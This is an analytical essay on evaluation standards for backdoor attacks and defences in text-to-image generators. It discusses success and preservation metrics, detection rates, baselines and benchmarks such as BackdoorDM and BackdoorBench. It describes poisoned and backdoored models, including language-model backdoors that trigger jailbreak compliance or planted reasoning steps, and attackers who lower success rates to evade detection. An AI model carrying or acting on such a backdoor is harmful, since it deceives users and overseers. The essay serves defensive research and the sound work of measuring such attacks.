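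In *BlackMirror*, Li and colleagues look at the output instead. They ask a vision-language model whether the target is in the image. If the answer is no, they treat the image as benign because the backdoor didn't activate.

The two definitions are equivalent if the backdoor always works. But suppose it activates on 40% of triggered prompts, about BadT2I's success rate in BackdoorDM. Of 2,000 prompts, 1,000 contain the trigger but only 400 produce the target. A detector that flags exactly the 1,000 triggered prompts is 100% accurate under the first definition but 70% accurate under the second, which counts 600 of those flags as false alarms. Flagging only the 400 successful attacks reverses these scores. Which detector is better depends on whether the defender wants to find tampered prompts or stop harmful images.

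Chen and colleagues measure detection success rate, the share of triggered inputs that a defence flags, and defence accuracy, which they test on equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs. T2IShield is a defence that looks for unusual attention patterns inside the generator. Against VillanDiffusion, one version of it had a detection success rate of 96.7% but an accuracy of only 75.0%. If both figures come from the same test, the defence correctly classified 2 × 75.0 − 96.7 = 53.3% of clean inputs and wrongly flagged almost half.

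Detection rates can also vary more than attack success rates. Over six random seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SemBD's success rate stayed between 99.8% and 100%, while the same version of T2IShield's detection rate ranged from 12.0% to 36.4%. The single figure in Chen and colleagues' main results, 25.8%, doesn't show this spread.

Defences that modify the generator need a measure of clean performance as well as attack success rate, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether the defence has damaged the images. When Chen and colleagues pruned half the weights of a model backdoored with SemBD, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but image quality worsened, with FID rising from 23.83 to 47.53. Pruning 30% of the weights damaged the images less but left the success rate at 97%.

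### Where practice has converged

Papers now tend to use similar tools even when they don't use the same protocol. Nearly all use FID and the CLIP score for clean prompts, and LPIPS is common. Many use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or COCO captions, and the attacks chosen for comparison are often BadT2I, EvilEdit and *Rickrolling the Artist*. Chen and Zhu start the clean and backdoored models from the same noise when they compare images, as does *When LoRA Betrays*.

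Papers have also converged somewhat on asking a model about the image. Li and colleagues use almost the same question as BackdoorDM: "Does the image contain {object}? Answer yes or no strictly." They adapt it for patches and styles, much as Lin and colleagues do. *Tuning Just Enough* also relies partly on yes/no questions, while *When LoRA Betrays* has Gemini sort images into classes instead. These similarities don't show that BackdoorDM influenced the papers, since multimodal models had become an obvious choice for judging images. The papers still use different models and instructions, with different error rates.

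Preservation scores are much less common. Chen and colleagues, *When LoRA Betrays* and *Tuning Just Enough* do not report a separate one. SemBD replaces the entire scene, so it has little to preserve, but *Tuning Just Enough* defines its object attack as changing one object and keeping the rest of the prompt. In its example, "A dog on the bench" should produce a bird on the bench. If the bench disappeared, the image could still count as a success, and the only sign of the loss would be a lower CLIP similarity to the target prompt.

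## What a well-defined standard would have to fix

Two evaluators who test the same attack should get the same success rate, apart from random variation. EvilEdit's published rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 range from 37.1% to 100%, so a standard has to hold constant whatever made them differ.

Published work already supplies some of the rules. Lin and colleagues choose their measures by target type and report attack success, preservation, clean performance and resource use separately. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends repeated runs, public code and shared protocols. Several other requirements are inferred from failures in earlier comparisons: a stored list of questions for every prompt, the judge's error rates on each attack, and a joint rate for images that show both attack success and preservation.

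### A written condition and a named judge

Each target type needs a success condition precise enough to classify borderline images. For an attack that replaces a dog with a cat, the condition could be that the image shows at least one cat and no dog. An image showing both animals would then fail, although it passes BackdoorDM's example question about "any cat".

The evaluator also needs a rule for which other content counts. The worked examples in Lin and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o come close to one. When the backdoor replaces the dogs in "Three black dogs running on the beach", the example keeps only the beach and drops the dogs' number, colour and action. When the target is a black-and-white style, the example keeps the three dogs and the beach but drops both the colour and the running, although a change of style shouldn't affect what the dogs are doing. GPT-4o still has to apply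 these examples to every new prompt, and may do so differently each time. A standard could avoid this by storing the finished questions with each prompt.

When a backdoor's target is a fixed image, the metric needs a distance threshold. *TooBad* (2026), which presents an attack on diffusion models, reports the share of outputs within a low distance of the target, along with the average MSE and SSIM. A standard should require papers to state the threshold and the pixel range with these figures.

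The standard must also specify the judge's exact version and instructions, and give its error rates on human-labelled outputs from each attack. A second automatic judge is an easy extra check. *PEPPER* (2025), a paper on defending text-to-image models, measures success with both CLIP and GPT-4o. But both judges can make the same mistake, so human labels are still necessary.

### Prompts, models and repeated runs

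Researchers disagree about which prompts make a fair test. *Tuning Just Enough* used ChatGPT to write simple prompts such as "a dog on the sofa" for its object attack, because COCO captions are often too generic or noisy for judging a specific object. Lin and colleagues chose complex captions because they are closer to practical use. Both choices are reasonable, since simple prompts test whether the backdoor works at all and complex captions test whether it still works when the prompt asks for many other things. A standard could include a fixed set of each, with results reported separately.

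The standard should also cover more than one generation of models. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tests its defence on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer to remove noise. Testing attacks on a similar range would show whether they depend on an older design.

Fixing the seeds for image generation makes a test repeatable, but the backdoor can vary between training runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one classifier experiment ten times. Accuracy on clean images stayed stable under most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly under more than half of them. A generator's backdoor may vary less or more than this, so a standard should require several training runs.

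Many attacks are fast enough to train repeatedly. Lin and colleagues list running times for the five object-replacement attacks that range from 17 seconds for EvilEdit to almost four hours for BadT2I and total about 5.3 hours. Training each attack five times would take about 27 hours on the same hardware, plus the time to generate and judge the images. A single run of VillanCond takes 29 hours, so a standard might allow fewer runs for slow attacks as long as researchers report the number.

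A standard would also have to specify how each attack's training settings are chosen. Abad and colleagues suggest that evaluators either use the default settings for every method or put the same effort into tuning each one. Their advice concerns defences, but it applies equally to attacks. An author who tunes a new attack carefully and runs older ones with their default settings gives the new attack an advantage.

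### Which model provides the baseline

Benchmarks for language models show how much a baseline can change the reading of a success rate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, tested backdoored language models with and without the trigger, and ran the original models through the same tests. One of the targets was jailbreaking, where the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. For the attack called BadNets, the results on two models were:

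| Model | Original model, with trigger (%) | Backdoored model, without trigger (%) | Backdoored model, with trigger (%) | Excess rate over original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 15.79 | 9.09 | 90.91 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 83.21 | 57.92 | 89.80 | 39 |

The success rates are about one point apart, but the excess rates, calculated here from the published figures, are 50 points apart because Mistral already complied with most of the harmful requests before the attack.

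Even 39% may be misleading, because the retraining seems to have made the backdoored Mistral more cautious. Without the trigger, it complied less often than the original. With 57.92% as the baseline, the excess rate would be 76%. A fairer control would be a model given the same training without the poisoned examples.

The same control matters for clean performance. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text as input, reports that Qwen2.5-VL's captioning score rose from 37.6 before the attacks to between about 136 and 139 after them. The backdoors are unlikely to have caused this improvement. The training data included captions from COCO, which was also used for the test, so the model probably learned the style of the reference captions. That gain could hide any damage from the backdoor. *When LoRA Betrays* used a suitable control, comparing its malicious add-on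 with a harmless one.

Reports should list the backdoored model's results without the trigger separately. In one BackdoorVLM test of an image trigger, the backdoored LLaVA model substituted the attacker's concept in 17.1% of cases with the trigger and 11.2% without it. The original model never did. The backdoor therefore accounts for the full 17.1%, but the trigger adds only about six points. The other 11 come from the backdoor activating when it shouldn't.

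Image generators also depart from their prompts without any trigger. BlackMirror, a detection method by Li and colleagues, looks for content in the image that doesn't match the prompt. When it treated every mismatch as a sign of a backdoor, it wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts on average. Checking whether the mismatch recurred across several images lowered this to 15%. A test that counts unexpected content as success therefore needs a baseline for how often that content appears without an attack, even if the target seems unusual.

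### Counting success and preservation together

An attacker who wants to replace a dog without arousing suspicion needs the cat and the umbrella in the same picture. The joint rate is the share of images that achieve both:

joint rate = (1/N) × Σ S_i × K_i

S_i is 1 if image i meets the success condition, K_i is 1 if the image keeps the other content, and each is 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when both are 1.

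The two separate averages set limits on the joint rate but don't determine it. If a is the share of images that show the target and b the share that keep the rest, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(a, b)

If 61% of the images contain a cat (a) and 85% keep the whole scene (b), the joint rate can be as high as 61%, if every image with a cat keeps the scene, or as low as 46%, if every image that loses part of the scene has a cat. In the second case, the attack achieves its full aim less than half the time, even though both averages look fairly high.

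These numbers resemble EvilEdit's in BackdoorDM, but the benchmark's preservation score can't simply take the place of b, because it averages fractions. An image that keeps three details out of four adds 0.75 to the total, while K_i would be 0. If every prompt had four such details, an average of 85% could come from two very different sets of images:

| Images that keep everything | Other images | Average preservation | Possible joint rate if 61% show the target |
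|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% lose all four details | 85% | 46% to 61% |
| 40% | 60% lose one detail each | 85% | 1% to 40% |

Lin and colleagues could probably calculate the joint rate without generating new images. They instruct GPT-4o to judge success and preservation in a single pass and return both scores for each image. Anyone with those records could count the images that pass both tests.

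BackdoorLLM is a partial precedent for counting two conditions together. In one attack on step-by-step reasoning, Li, Huang and colleagues measured how often the response contained the attacker's planted step and how often it also reached the attacker's exact answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the planted step appeared in 82.5% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but only 8.6% also reached the answer. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the figures were 99.2% and 84.4%. Counting only the planted step would hide most of the difference between the models. Both conditions concern the attacker's target, so the example doesn't show how to measure preservation.

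Requiring every detail is strict, since clean generators often miss some of what a prompt asks for. To measure how strict it is, the evaluator can give the clean model the target prompt, such as "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella", and calculate the share of images that contain every detail. A perfect attack should score about the same. Zhai and colleagues similarly used clean images from the target prompt as a reference for their CLIP scores.

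### A full report for one attack

Suppose an evaluator tests a dog-to-cat backdoor on 200 different prompts, with one image per prompt. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Measure | Images out of 200 | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate: a cat and no dog | 150 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| Baseline: clean model, same triggered prompts | 20 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| Excess rate | – | 72% | 65% to 78% |
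| Preservation: all other content present | 130 | 65% | 58% to 71% |
| Joint rate: success and preservation | 90 | 45% | 38% to 52% |
| Reference: clean model, target prompts, everything present | 156 | 78% | 72% to 83% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger, everything present | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| Clean model, no trigger, everything present | 164 | 82% | 76% to 87% |

The excess rate is (0.75 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.72. Its interval is approximate because the calculation assumes the two sets of images are independent, although they come from the same prompts.

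This backdoor replaces the dog and leaves the rest of the scene intact in fewer than half the images (the joint rate), but a paper that reported only the attack success rate would describe it as working three times out of four. The clean model does the equivalent in 78% of images when prompted directly for a cat, so the difficulty of the prompts doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The joint rate's own baseline can't exceed 10%, because the clean model met the success condition in only 20 images.

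In these counts, failed attacks also raise the preservation score. Of the 150 images where the attack succeeded, 90 (60%) kept the other content, compared with 40 of the 50 (80%) where it failed. The score over all 200 images is therefore 65%.

On prompts without the trigger, the two models differ by only two points, which could easily be chance. This difference isn't evidence of general damage, but prompts close to the trigger or the target could still be affected and need a separate test.

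The report should also list the judge's version and error rates, the generator and its sampler settings, the seeds and the number of training runs. To show what resources the attack needs, it should give the training time on a named graphics card, the number of poisoned examples and the number of parameters changed. The intervals in the table apply to one trained model, so an evaluator who trains the backdoor five times should report all five results.

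### What happened with classifiers

Classifier research has had a common benchmark for longer. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports results for 11,492 attack-defence combinations. Its leaderboard, poisoned data and backdoored models are public, so researchers can test a new defence on the same models as everyone else.

BackdoorBench measures both the attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the classifier still assigns to their correct class. The two can't add up to more than 100%, since a classifier gives each image one label. Generators have no such limit, because a generator asked for a dog can produce a picture that also contains the attacker's target, such as a cat. Evaluating a defence for generators therefore requires checking both whether the attacker's target is gone and whether the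 requested content has returned.

One of BackdoorBench's other measures is a warning against compressing results into a single score. The defence effectiveness rate combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that lowers the ASR by 90 points and clean accuracy by 30 scores 0.80, the same as one that lowers the ASR by 60 points and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The first has ruined the model for many users, while the second has left much of the backdoor in place. A defence that does nothing scores 0.50. The joint rate avoids this problem because it counts images rather than trading off two averages, but it should still be reported with the separate rates.

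Wu and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned data affects results in unexpected ways. Under four defences that retrain the model on clean images, attacks tended to become more successful as the share rose, and then much less successful as it rose further. A comparison at a single poisoning rate could therefore favour either the attack or the defence.

An earlier version of BackdoorBench appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, but it did not settle how researchers evaluate defences. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences:

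| Evaluation practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Provide source code | about 80% |
| Report attack success rate, AI conferences | about 65% |
| Report attack success rate, security conferences | about 80% |
| Report clean accuracy, AI conferences | about 48% |
| Report clean accuracy, security conferences | about 39% |
| Test an attacker who knows about the defence | about 58% |
| Report running time | about 5% |
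| Report how stealthy the attacks are | 9 of 183 papers |

The most surprising result is how few papers report clean accuracy, since a defence can remove a backdoor by destroying the model. The counts combine papers from before and after 2022, so they can't show whether BackdoorBench improved reporting. They do show that a field with a public benchmark can still lack common reporting habits.

(One of the study's own figures lacks a clear definition. Its introduction has over 73% of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, while its conclusion has 73% tested only on them. The second claim is much stronger.)

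Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments. The defences PDB and NAD gave the best overall results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but neither remained usable on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million larger photographs. Only Meta-Sift, another defence, removed the backdoors there while keeping accuracy high. The researchers conclude that evaluators should choose datasets, models and attacks that differ from one another instead of just adding more. A benchmark for image generators that went no further than Stable Diffusion 1.5 would also risk giving high scores to defences that fail on other models.

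The successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time. Abad and colleagues therefore call for a public list of baseline results, so that researchers need not repeat the experiments. For image generators, the list should include the images as well as the scores. Other researchers could then apply a new judge or calculate a joint rate without retraining the models.

### Objections to a common standard

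Attackers' aims differ too much for a single test of success. A test for a frozen video, for example, would not work for a watercolour style. A standard can still have a shared core, with a separate module for each target type. The core would cover the baseline, the intervals, clean performance and the resources an attack needs. Each module would define success and specify whether preservation applies.

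Research on language models already has a rough version of such a standard. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluations that always cover attack success and clean performance but measure them differently for each task. For clean performance, researchers use accuracy for classification, the BLEU score for translation and the ROUGE score for summaries.

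Modules make results comparable only within a target type. In BackdoorVLM, the same text trigger made LLaVA refuse to answer in 100% of cases but substitute one concept for another in only 73%. The gap may be due more to the two targets than to the attack, so an overall ranking that averaged them would depend on how many targets of each kind the benchmark included.

A harder problem is that authors choose which module applies to their attack. Letting them declare their aim would be fair to attacks such as the hidden prompt, which is meant to remove the original scene. But authors could also claim, after a poor preservation result, that they never meant to keep the scene. Reporting the joint rate for every attack on a text prompt would remove the reason to do so. Readers could ignore that rate where the attacker has no reason to preserve the scene.

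Researchers may also optimise for a fixed metric. If the metric were GPT-4o's answer to a known question, such as whether an image shows a cat, an author could adjust an attack until the answer was yes, whether or not people saw a cat. This risk exists even without an official standard. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers rely heavily on CIFAR-10, ResNet classifiers and a few old attacks, and they warn that defences may be overfitted to these conditions.

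Organisers could keep some test prompts secret, use a second judge and have people label a fresh sample of images each year. But if prompts are secret, someone has to run every submission, and outsiders can't check the results. Replacing the secret set at intervals and publishing the old one would be a workable compromise.

Finally, Riaz and Yu argue that an attacker may deliberately accept a low attack success rate to make a backdoor harder to detect. A standard should therefore present this rate as a measure of how often the target appears, and set no threshold below which a model counts as safe.
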